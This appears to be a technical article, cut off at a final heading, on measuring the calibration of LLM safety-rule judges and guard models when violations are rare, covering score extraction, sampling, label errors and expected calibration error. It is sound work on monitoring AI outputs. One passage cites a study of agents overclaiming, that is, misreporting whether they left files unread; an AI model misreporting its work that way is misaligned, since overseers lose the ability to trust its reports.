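# Measuring the calibration of safety-rule judges when violations are rare

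## What a safety-rule judge reports and what calibration means

A safety-rule judge is a language model or trained classifier that reads an AI system's output and estimates how likely it is to break a written rule. Developers use judges to block bad answers before users see them and to grade models during testing and training. The estimate, called the violation score, is a probability between 0 and 1. Calibration is how closely these scores match the actual rate of violations. If a judge is well calibrated, about 30% of the outputs it scores at 0.3 break the rule.

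Calibration is hard to check because most outputs of a deployed system break no rule. An average over all outputs mostly reflects how the judge treats harmless text, and the few violations, which are the reason for having a judge, barely affect it.

### Rules, outputs and judges

A rule is a sentence or paragraph of ordinary language. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. A user asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old who sleeps badly, and the AI system answers that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. The rule prohibits giving regulated advice. Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model acting as the judge, classified the answer as breaking the rule.

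When the researchers gave the same judge the whole ruleset, including the regulated-advice rule, it found no violation. Liao and colleagues ran six judges on 500 conversations and 57 rules. For between 64.9% and 78.9% of the rules, verdicts differed by a statistically significant amount depending on whether the judge saw the rule alone or within the full ruleset. Nearly all the shifts were towards leniency with the full ruleset. A violation score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the judge, and a judge that is well calibrated with one rule per call may not be with fifty.

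The wording of a rule matters as much as the context. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained judges for AI agents (systems that act through software tools) on policies of 1 to 100 rules. They give the example of a failed tool call, which breaks a rule against attempting the operation but complies with a rule against completing it.

The judge models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) take a written policy and a piece of content, then return a conclusion with the reasoning behind it, so a developer can change the policy without retraining. A traditional classifier never sees the policy and has to infer it from thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its policy-reading models. The difference between the two designs hardly matters for measuring calibration, which requires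 only a score and a true label for each output.

### Where the score comes from

A language model produces text, and there are several ways to get a probability out of it. These methods can give different numbers for the same output.

The most direct way uses the model's own token probabilities. Before each token (a word or piece of a word), the model computes a raw number, a logit, for every token that could come next. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, studied guard models, the usual name for judges that filter a chatbot's traffic. They took the logits $z$ of the two possible answers and rescaled them so that the two probabilities add up to 1:

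$$\text{violation score} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

Suppose a model puts probability 0.06 on "unsafe", 0.54 on "safe" and the remainder on other words. The violation score is then 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.54), or 0.10.

Many providers do not provide these probabilities. According to Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, Anthropic offered none for any Claude model as of March 2026, and OpenAI withholds them for its reasoning models while reasoning is switched on. When the probabilities are available, they can be useless. With structured output, the standard format for automated evaluation, Qi and colleagues found that more than 99% of them were above 0.999. On a benchmark of news summaries, a randomly chosen correct verdict had a higher token probability than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 37% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.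 A likely reason is that the judge writes its analysis first, and the analysis leaves only one plausible verdict. These tests concerned factual accuracy, so the problem may be larger or smaller for safety rules.

One can also ask the judge to state a confidence from 0 to 100 with its verdict. This works with any model, but the number usually describes confidence in the verdict, so it has to be converted to a violation score. For example, "compliant, 90" becomes 0.10. *CLSGen* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to give probabilities with explanations, cites several studies that found stated confidence systematically too high. Qi and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities on four in-house checks at the recruitment company Indeed. Token probabilities were better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones on three checks, and stated confidence was better on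 the fourth.

A third way to get a score is to ask the judge the same question several times and use the share of "violation" verdicts. This costs more, and it works poorly for rare events. With eight calls, the smallest score above 0 is 0.125, so a risk of 1 in 100 cannot be represented. Judges also tend to give the same verdict each time. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged eight times whether the agent in each of 774 runs had admitted to leaving files unread. All eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of the runs, which would make the score for those runs 0 or 1. Verdicts are less stable on other judging tasks. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a single call matched the majority of 50 calls 86.6% of the time, and reaching 95% took 11 calls.

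Stability does not imply correctness. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that a measure of disagreement between votes gives a unanimously wrong panel the same value as a unanimously right one. More votes can even make the verdict less accurate. If each call is independently right with probability $p$, a majority vote is more likely to be right than a single call when $p$ is above one half, and less likely when it is below. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives an example from coding tasks, where the judge was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the criteria. On those criteria, its correctness fell from 10.5% with one vote to 2.4% with seven.

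A less common design, from *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026), compares how well a text fits the label "unsafe" with how well it fits "safe", and converts the difference into a probability. The conversion assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, but unsafe texts are much rarer in ordinary traffic.

In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn that these signals are not interchangeable. A model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse, so a calibration result is hard to interpret without knowing which signal was measured.

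### Two meanings of calibration

The standard illustration is a weather forecast. If a meteorologist gives a 0.7 chance of rain, nobody can tell from that one day whether 0.7 was right. Over all the days with a forecast of 0.7, however, it should rain on about 70% of them, and the same should hold for every other number the meteorologist uses. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, turn this into a definition that carries over directly to judges. The violation score is calibrated if, for every value $q$ that it takes,

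$$P(\text{violation} \mid \text{score} = q) = q.$$

Research on guard models mostly defines calibration differently, in terms of the judge's verdict. The verdict is "violation" if the score exceeds a threshold, here 0.5, and "compliant" otherwise. The verdict confidence is the probability that the judge gives to its own verdict, which is the score for a "violation" verdict and one minus the score for a "compliant" one. For example, an output with a score of 0.05 gets the verdict "compliant" with confidence 0.95. Verdict confidence is calibrated if, among all verdicts with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct.

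A calibrated violation score guarantees calibrated verdict confidence, but not the reverse. Gupta and Ramdas show why with a made-up medical example, adapted here to a safety-rule judge. Suppose the judge gives half of all outputs a score of 0.6 and flags them, but only 20% of those break the rule. It gives the other half a score of 0.4 and passes them, and all of those comply. The verdict confidence is 0.6 throughout. The verdicts are right 20% of the time in the first half and 100% of the time in the second, which averages to exactly 60%. The judge's verdict confidence is therefore perfectly calibrated, even though both of its violation scores are too high by 0.4.

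The errors cancel because verdict confidence pools "violation" and "compliant" verdicts that have the same number. Gupta and Ramdas object that people always receive the confidence together with the verdict, so a useful guarantee should hold for each verdict separately. With only two possible verdicts, the verdict and its confidence together give the violation score, so their objection supports the first definition. The objection is especially strong when violations are rare, because the pool then consists almost entirely of "compliant" verdicts.

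Calibration under either definition is also separate from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from its scores which answers to doubt. Similarly, if 1% of outputs break a rule, a judge that gave every output a score of 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated but would not help find the violations.

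Accurate judges can also report poorly calibrated probabilities. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve benchmarks and found that they tended to be overconfident. Several gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. Two years later, Lek and colleagues found similar overconfidence in Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, which were among the best classifiers in their comparison but had less reliable probabilities than the new judge. They also fed prompts to the judges a piece at a time. The probability of "unsafe" often jumped to near certainty when a suspicious phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, even if the full request was harmless.

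Developers seldom publish figures that would let outsiders check a model's calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. They describe the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

### Counting the errors

Many users of a judge look only at its verdicts. Comparing these with the true labels gives a two-by-two table. The table below shows the results for Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B on the 1,000 test cases of Feng and colleagues, with counts calculated from their published percentages.

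| | Verdict "violation" | Verdict "compliant" |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 137 | 363 |
| Complies | 47 | 453 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that break the rules, which for Qwen3Guard is 137 of 184, or 74%. Recall is the share of violations that the judge flags, here 137 of 500, or 27%. The false-alarm rate is the share of compliant cases that it flags, here 47 of 500, or 9%. Recall is probably low because Qwen3Guard was trained on general harm categories, while this test uses rules that vary from case to case.

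Overall accuracy in this table is 59%, but that figure doesn't show whether the judge more often misses violations or raises false alarms. Judges differ a good deal in this. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, compared the verdicts of several language models with human labels. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they raised false alarms under every prompt. Fanar missed about fourteen violations for each false alarm with one prompt and about twenty with another, though including examples in the prompt lowered the ratio to about five. Another judge in the same study raised false alarms more often than it missed violations under every prompt.

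Half of the test cases in the table are violations. This makes it easier to compare judges, but violations are much rarer in the traffic a deployed judge evaluates.

### How rare the cases are

Public data on real traffic is scarce. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) provides some of the most useful, estimating how often ChatGPT users touch on three kinds of mental-health concern.

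| Category | Share of messages | Share of weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 0.07% |
| Indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03% | 0.15% |

We would expect 10,000 messages to contain one, five and three of these respectively. The categories overlap, so adding the rows does not give a total, and OpenAI cautions that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), still calls such cases uncommon and gives no new estimates of their frequency.

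These are rates of sensitive conversations, not of rule violations, because a message about suicide breaks no rule and ChatGPT may answer it well. A rule about how to answer such messages can be broken only in those conversations, so its violation rate over all traffic should be even lower.

OpenAI explains in a footnote that this rarity forces it to trade precision against recall: "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives." It compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A test that finds every sick person and wrongly flags only 0.1% of healthy ones would flag about ten healthy people for each sick one.

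### The worked example

The following invented data set contains 10,000 outputs, each with a judge's score against one rule and a correct label. Getting such labels is a separate problem, since a modest random sample might contain hardly any violations. Here, 100 of the outputs break the rule. This 1% violation rate is higher than OpenAI's figures, but it keeps the numbers easy to follow. For simplicity, the judge uses only four scores.

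| Violation score | Outputs | True violations | Observed violation rate | Verdict | Verdict confidence | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 9,500 | 19 | 0.002 | compliant | 0.998 | 99.8% |
| 0.05 | 300 | 15 | 0.05 | compliant | 0.95 | 95% |
| 0.40 | 100 | 16 | 0.16 | compliant | 0.60 | 84% |
| 0.95 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | violation | 0.95 | 50% |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | | | 99% |

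The two lower groups are exactly calibrated. In the two upper groups, the judge overstates the risk badly. Outputs scored 0.40 violate the rule 16% of the time, and outputs scored 0.95 violate it 50% of the time. The scores imply 135 violations among those 200 outputs, but there are only 66.

With a threshold of 0.5, the judge flags only the 100 outputs it scored 0.95. It catches 50 violations and misses 50, so precision and recall are both 50%. The other 50 flagged outputs are false alarms, out of 9,900 compliant outputs, so the false-alarm rate is about 0.5%. Overall, 99% of the verdicts are correct, the same accuracy as a judge that never flags anything.

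Verdict confidence obscures how well the violation scores are calibrated. Outputs scored 0.05 and outputs scored 0.95 both have a confidence of 0.95, and their 400 pooled verdicts are 84% correct. This moderate shortfall combines the 0.05 group, which has no calibration error, with the 0.95 group, where the stated probability of a violation is nearly twice the true rate. For outputs scored 0.40, the verdict is "compliant" with confidence 0.60 and is right 84% of the time, so the judge appears underconfident in its verdict, although its violation score is far too high.

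The two badly calibrated groups make up 2% of the outputs but contain two thirds of the violations. Which measurements would reveal them to someone without this table?

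## Collecting labelled cases when few outputs break the rule

Finding the two badly calibrated groups takes true labels as well as scores, and someone has to read the outputs to produce the labels. A team with the worked example's 10,000 scores and a budget for 1,000 labels must choose which outputs to label. It can pick them at random, build a benchmark with extra violations, or pick mostly high-scoring outputs and correct for that choice afterwards.

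### A plain random sample

On average, a random sample of 1,000 outputs contains 10 violations. That is enough to roughly estimate the overall violation rate, with a 95% interval from 0.5% to 1.8%. The high scores are harder to check, because only about 10 of the sampled outputs come from the 0.95 group. If 5 of those 10 break the rule, the 95% interval for the group's violation rate runs from 19% to 81%. The team would learn that 0.95 is too high, but not whether the true rate is nearer to 0.2 or 0.8. Recall would be just as uncertain if the judge had flagged 5 of the 10 violations in the sample.

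These are exact binomial intervals. They exclude a true rate only if it would produce a count at least as extreme as the observed one less than 2.5% of the time. The usual shortcut, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, is unreliable for small counts. With no violations in 100 labels, its interval has zero width. The exact calculation uses the probability of finding no violations in $n$ labels, which is $(1-r)^n$ if the true rate is $r$. This probability falls to 5% when $r$ is about $3/n$, so after 100 labels without a violation the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

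### A benchmark enriched with violations

Deliberately adding violations to the labelled set removes the shortage. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) say that the ideal labelled set for testing judges, which they call a golden set, has equal numbers of violating and compliant cases. They add that such sets are hard to build because nobody knows the labels in advance, rare behaviour is expensive to collect, and the set needs responses from several AI systems, since a judge may treat some systems differently from others.

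The image-sharing platform Pinterest has built a labelled set for adult content. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) explains that experts label the cases and that the set deliberately over-represents rare content and edge cases. To choose new candidates, the system uses a model to estimate how closely each one resembles the items already in the set, and favours the least similar ones.

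In principle, recall and the false-alarm rate carry over from such a set to real traffic, because recall is computed only over violating cases and the false-alarm rate only over compliant ones. Precision and calibration, however, depend on the mix of the two. If a team built a half-and-half benchmark from the worked example, 95% of the outputs scored 0.40 would be violations, compared with 16% in the original data. The judge would seem to greatly understate the risk at that score, when it actually overstates it. Converting scores between violation rates is possible but requires further assumptions.

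Recall measured on the benchmark also applies to real traffic only if the violations in the two are similar. Blatant violations are easier to collect and easier for the judge to catch, which makes recall look too high. A team that finds all its violations by reading what the judge flagged will measure a recall of 100%.

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a language model's labels for psychological risk factors matched a human annotator's in 92.4% of 2,959 cases, covering 644 responses. Because positive cases were rare, the researchers chose the responses using a mix of class balancing and stratification. They warn that the 92.4% describes agreement on this targeted sample, not accuracy in the wider population.

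### Weighting the sample towards high scores

A team can select outputs at random but give high scores a better chance. As long as it knows the probability $\pi_i$ with which it selected each output $i$, it can undo the distortion by counting each labelled case $1/\pi_i$ times. This is inverse-probability weighting. With $y_i = 1$ for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimated violation rate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i 1/\pi_i}.$$

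Every output needs some chance of selection, however low its score, because nothing in the sample can stand in for outputs with none.

Suppose the team uses its 1,000 labels on all 500 outputs in the upper three groups and a random 500 of the 9,500 in the lowest. Each output in the lowest group then has a 500/9,500 probability of being labelled, so each label from that group has a weight of 19. The table shows the results the team can expect.

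| Violation score | Random sample: labels | Violations found | Weighted sample: labels | Violations found | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 950 | 1.9 | 500 | 1 | 19 |
| 0.05 | 30 | 1.5 | 300 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 10 | 1.6 | 100 | 16 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 5 | 100 | 50 | 1 |
| All | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 82 | |

The weighted sample contains eight times as many violations as the plain random sample. The upper groups contribute 81 to the estimated total, and the single violation sampled from the lowest group counts as 19, which gives the correct total of 100. The standard error of this estimate is about 18 violations, compared with 30 for the plain random sample.

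Unequal weights also have a cost. The standard measure of it is the effective sample size, which the statistician Leslie Kish proposed. With $a_i$ as the weight of case $i$,

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size here is 1,000 with equal weights and only about 550 for the weighted sample, yet the weighted sample gives the more precise estimate. The formula uses only the weights, so it doesn't account for the benefit of labelling where the violations are. A low effective sample size is best read as a warning that a few heavily weighted cases may dominate the result.

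The team can measure the judge's precision by labelling only the 200 outputs in the two upper groups, which also gives the exact violation rates for those groups, 16% and 50%. If the team treats those outputs as a sample of future traffic, the intervals for these rates are 9% to 25% and 40% to 60%. The judge's scores for both groups are clearly too high.

Estimating recall takes many more labels, because it depends on the violations that the judge missed, and some of those are among the 9,500 outputs with the lowest scores. If 100 labels from that group contain no violations, the true rate could still be 3%, which would mean about 285 missed violations. If the team labels 3,000 and finds 6 violations, the interval for the number in the whole group runs from 7 to 41. (It is slightly narrower if the calculation accounts for the sample being nearly a third of the group.) If the upper three groups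 are fully labelled, the 100 extra labels place recall between 14% and 62%, and the 3,000 place it between 41% and 57%.

A team can also label cases in batches and use the results so far to choose the next batch, as *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) proposes. The method can target a particular measure, such as a whole precision-recall curve.

### Pinterest's production system

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a weighted sampling design that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to measure the share of views that go to posts breaking a given policy. The sampling problem is the same for AI outputs.

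Each post $j$ has a number of views $C_j$ and a risk score $s_j$ from Pinterest's existing safety models. Its sampling weight is

$$w_j = C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma} + \epsilon).$$

The exponents $\nu$ and $\gamma$ set how strongly views and risk affect selection. With both at 0, every post has the same chance of selection. Pinterest sets both to 1 in production, so a post's chance is roughly proportional to its views times its risk score. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps every post's chance above zero. Posts without a score receive a typical one, such as the day's median, so that new content can enter the sample.

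To draw $m$ posts from tens of millions, the system gives each post a random number $U_j$ between 0 and 1, computes $-\log(U_j)/w_j$, where $w_j$ is the post's weight, and keeps the $m$ posts with the smallest results. Posts with larger weights are more likely to be kept. This needs only one pass through the data.

The estimator is the weighted formula above with each post counted by its views. If $p_i$ is the probability of drawing post $i$ and $Y_i$ its label,

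$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i C_i Y_i/p_i}{\sum_i C_i/p_i}.$$

For the 95% interval, the system computes a residual for each draw, $e_i = C_i(Y_i - \hat\theta)/p_i$. With $\bar e$ as the average residual and $\hat X$ as the average of $C_i/p_i$, the interval is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{\hat X^2}\cdot\frac{\sum_i (e_i-\bar e)^2}{m(m-1)}}.$$

A violation with many views and a low chance of selection has a huge residual and makes the interval much wider. Pinterest therefore also resamples each day's draws many times as a check, and flags days when a few posts dominate the estimate.

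A team setting up the system for a new policy goes through four steps:

1. It decides how small a weekly change it needs to detect and guesses the violation rate from a pilot or a similar policy. Together these determine the effective sample size it needs. By Pinterest's formulas, detecting a 10% relative change in a 1% violation rate takes an effective sample of about 22,000 labels a day.
2. It starts with $\nu = 1$, tries $\gamma$ at 0 and 1, and sets $\epsilon$ below the lowest observed risk score.
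3. It runs both versions for a few days and records the effective sample size, the number of violations found and the width of the interval.
4. It raises $\gamma$ until the sample contains enough violations and then stops, provided the effective sample size is still large enough.

The last step matters because sampling more violations does not always improve the estimate. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 posts, 0.5% of them violations, and drew 10,000 at a time. Raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the interval by 46%. At $\gamma = 4$ the share reached 20%, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at $\gamma = 1$, because a few extreme weights determined each estimate. In production, Pinterest found that including the risk score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample, depending on the policy.

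The estimate can be right on average even with a poor risk score. When the researchers made the simulated score much worse at separating violations from other posts, the average error stayed below 0.3% of the true rate, but the interval became 63% wider. The effective sample size hardly changed, so it didn't reflect this loss of precision. Pinterest's dashboards therefore also show the number of violations found.

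A language model labels the sampled posts according to a written policy. Before a new metric launches, Dobi and colleagues test the model and its prompt against expert labels and compare its measured rates with those from a majority vote of three human reviewers. After launch, reviewers keep checking a random part of the sample, and the team repeats the expert test on refreshed cases. Tian and colleagues also rerun the same model on an unchanged expert-labelled set, so any new errors point to a software fault.

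In two policy areas, Dobi and colleagues compared labellers with a single trained reviewer using F1, which combines precision and recall. A majority vote of three language-model labels scored 1.8 points below the reviewer in one area and 0.6 points below in the other, while a majority vote of three human reviewers scored 3.4 and 2.7 points above. Single models varied more. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's recall was 14 points below the reviewer's in one area and 4 points below in the other. Pinterest keeps its actual violation rates and error rates confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how large the remaining bias is.

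A team checking a judge can copy this design, using the violation score in place of the risk score. The labels must then come from a source other than the violation score, just as Pinterest uses the risk score to help select posts but not to label them.

### How many violations a calibration check needs

Published guidance on sample size comes mainly from medicine, where researchers test models that predict a patient's risk. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. An event is a case where the predicted outcome occurs, which for a judge means a violation.

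Later work found this too simple. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, simulated many such tests and found that precise calibration estimates often required more than 200 events and 200 non-events. The number also depended on how widely the model's predictions were spread. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, used the example of a model predicting deterioration in hospital patients with covid-19. Evaluating it required 949 patients, 408 of them with the outcome, mainly to estimate the calibration slope, which measures whether predictions are too extreme or not extreme enough. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* returned to the same example and found that measures based on yes-or-no verdicts needed fewer cases.

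Riley and colleagues also show how misleading a small test can be. They simulated a perfectly calibrated model and tested it repeatedly on 100 patients, about 43 of whom had the outcome. Among patients with a predicted risk of 0.9, the apparent rate of the outcome ranged from about 60% to 100% across tests.

At a 1% violation rate, a random sample would need about 10,000 labels to contain 100 violations and about 41,000 to contain 408. Even labelling every output in the worked example would only just reach the lower figure. These numbers are a rough guide for judges, since the outcome in the covid-19 example occurred in 43% of patients and Snell and colleagues' rarest setting had a base probability of 5%. Riley and colleagues do give one piece of medical advice that helps with rare violations: at the bare minimum, calibration estimates should be precise near the thresholds at which people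 make decisions. For a judge that blocks outputs, this means concentrating labels on scores around the blocking threshold, which a weighted sample makes possible.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows how to calculate how many human labels a study needs when language-model ratings supplement them. For safety assessments, the paper still treats expert ratings as the standard for checking a model's ratings.

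### Errors in the labels

So far the labels have been correct, but real reviewers make mistakes, and at low violation rates one kind of mistake matters far more than the other. Suppose a labeller recognises a share $r$ of the true violations and wrongly marks a share $f$ of the compliant cases as violations. If the true violation rate is $\theta$, Dobi and colleagues give the measured rate as

$$\theta^{(L)} = r\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta).$$

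The relative error is approximately $f/\theta - (1 - r + f)$. Missed violations can lower the measured rate by at most the share missed, but $f/\theta$ grows without limit as violations become rarer.

In their example, the violation rate and the false-positive rate are both 0.1%, so a million posts contain 1,000 violations. A labeller with 90% recall finds 900 of them and wrongly flags 999 of the 999,000 compliant posts. The measured violation rate is therefore 0.19%, nearly twice the true rate, and more than half of the flagged posts are compliant. OpenAI similarly warns that small differences in how it measures sensitive conversations can significantly change its reported estimates.

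If the true rate were 1%, the same labeller would report almost exactly 1%, because its misses and false positives happen to cancel. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes a real case in which a judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but its estimated rate was off by only 0.04. An accurate overall rate therefore doesn't show that the individual labels are good enough for a calibration check.

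In the worked example, suppose human reviewers find every violation but wrongly mark 1% of the compliant outputs as violations. The measured violation rate in the 0.95 group rises only from 50% to 50.5%. In the lowest group it rises from 0.2% to about 1.2%, so the judge's accurate score of 0.002 seems six times too low. That group appears to contain about 114 violations instead of 19, and the judge's recall appears to be about 25% instead of 50%.

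An error rate of 1% is not pessimistic. On Pinterest's adult-content set, Tian and colleagues found that a majority vote of three reviewers had a false-positive rate 2.8 percentage points lower than a single reviewer's, so the single reviewer must have wrongly marked at least 2.8% of the compliant items as violations. That set contains many edge cases, so errors on ordinary content are probably rarer.

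The remedy that takes the least work is to have experts recheck the outputs that reviewers marked as violations. Among 3,000 labels from the lowest group, reviewers with a 1% false-positive rate would mark about 36 outputs as violations, 30 of them wrongly, and experts can reread 36 outputs quickly. Pinterest does something similar when a measured rate jumps. It relabels the sample and sends the most influential positives to experts, who typically find that the false ones are borderline content. Reviewers should also work without seeing the judge's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* used a labelling form that displayed the verdict, and acknowledges that this pulls the labels towards the judge's.

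### Correcting a judged violation rate

If the error rates are known, one can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$\theta = \frac{\theta^{(L)} - f}{r - f}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It works for any imperfect labeller, including the judge itself, treating its flags as the labels. The judge in the worked example has a recall of 50% and a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%. If it flagged 1.5% of next month's outputs instead of 1%, the corrected violation rate would be 2%, twice the current rate.

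Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add an interval that accounts for the uncertainty in the error rates. These come from a set of human-labelled cases with $m_1$ violating and $m_0$ compliant ones. If the judge then flags a share $\hat p$ of $n$ new outputs, the variance of the corrected rate $\hat\theta$ is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{r(1-r)}{m_1}}{(r-f)^2}.$$

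Before computing the interval, they add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate, and about two of each to the count of flags. Otherwise, a judge that made no mistakes on a small labelled set would have estimated error rates of zero. In their simulations, the resulting interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while the interval around the raw judged rate almost never did.

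When violations are rare, most of the uncertainty in the corrected violation rate comes from estimating the judge's false-alarm rate. Suppose a team estimates the judge's error rates from 100 violating and 1,000 compliant cases, then applies the judge to 10,000 outputs. If the corrected rate is 1%, with an interval from about 0% to 2%, 80% of the variance comes from the false-alarm rate. For this judge, the variance is smallest with about 14 compliant cases for every violating one. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten cases of each kind and using the results to decide how many more of each to label.

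They also compare the corrected estimate with one that uses the same number of human labels and no judge. At a 1% violation rate, a judge would need to be right on just over 99% of both violating and compliant cases for the corrected estimate to have the lower variance. For the judge in the worked example, estimating the rate directly from a random sample of human labels gives about a third of the variance of the corrected estimate.

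The correction is more useful when a labelled set already exists and new traffic keeps arriving. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased even if the set and the traffic have different violation rates, so a benchmark enriched with violations can be used, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that these error rates can differ widely. When one judge graded two models' answers to biology questions, its recall minus its false-alarm rate was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. Correcting one model's results with the judge's error rates on the other can make the worse model look better, with a narrow interval around the wrong estimate.

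Fiedler found that a newer method, PPI++, is more stable with weak judges. It takes the violation rate in the human-labelled outputs and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's flag rates on new outputs and on the labelled ones. The method needs human labels for each system. Lee and colleagues also show that the simpler version becomes biased when the violation rate in the labelled set differs from the rate in the traffic.

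Very small labelled sets can make the Rogan–Gladen correction useless. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one false-positive rate was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative corrected rates to zero. Its classifier wrongly marked 3 of 94 negative cases as positive, so the corrected estimate is zero whenever the classifier marks fewer than 3.2% of cases as positive.

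Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. It applies the correction when the labeller's false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured violation rate, or when the bias approaches the smallest change the team wants to detect. If the measured rate is 0.1%, the false-positive limit is about 0.01%. Showing that a labeller stays below that limit would take about 30,000 compliant cases with no false positives.

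No correction helps if the judge flags nothing, because the corrected rate would be zero whatever the judge's recall. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports such a case from a judge in production. Finding out how many violations there were would require human labels on the outputs the judge passed.

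## Why expected calibration error can look good while the judge is wrong about violations

Once a team has correct labels, it can compare them with the judge's scores. The standard summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency. In the worked example, the ECE is a seemingly excellent 0.0069, even though the judge overstates the risk by 0.24 and 0.45 in the two groups that contain two thirds of the violations.

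### Calculating the ECE

Real scores rarely repeat exactly, so the calculation first sorts similar scores into bins, usually 10 to 20 of equal width. If bin $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ outputs, with average score $\bar s_b$ and observed violation rate $\bar y_b$, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar y_b - \bar s_b\right|.$$

The worked example has only four scores, so each can have its own bin.

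| Violation score | Share of outputs | Observed violation rate | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 95% | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 1% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.0024 |
| 0.95 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.0045 |
| All | 100% | | | 0.0069 |

Ten equal-width bins would merge the two lowest scores and give the same total. The average gap in the two upper groups is 0.345, fifty times the ECE, but those groups have only 2% of the weight.

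ECE penalizes a judge even less for understating the risk. If the judge gave every output a score of 0, its ECE would be 0.01, the same as the violation rate. Understatement can't add more than that, because scores can't go below 0 and so can't fall short of a bin's violation rate by more than the rate itself. If only one output in 10,000 were a violation, the same judge would have an ECE of 0.0001.

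Absolute differences also make large relative errors look small. *TCE* (Matsubara, Tax and colleagues, 2023) compares a score of 0.49 where the true rate is 0.50 with a score of 0.0001 where the true rate is 0.01. The absolute differences are almost equal, at 0.01 and 0.0099, but the second score is only a hundredth of the true rate.

A judge may well be worse on violations than on other outputs if few of its training examples were violations. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, studied linear classifiers, including ones trained on top of a frozen neural network. Training pushes the training cases of both classes away from the decision boundary, and it has to push the rarer class more. In a simulation where 15% of the cases belonged to the rarer class, this distorted the scores of more than half of those rarer cases. New cases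 aren't pushed, so accuracy on them drops more for the rarer class.

### Verdict confidence and the reliability diagram

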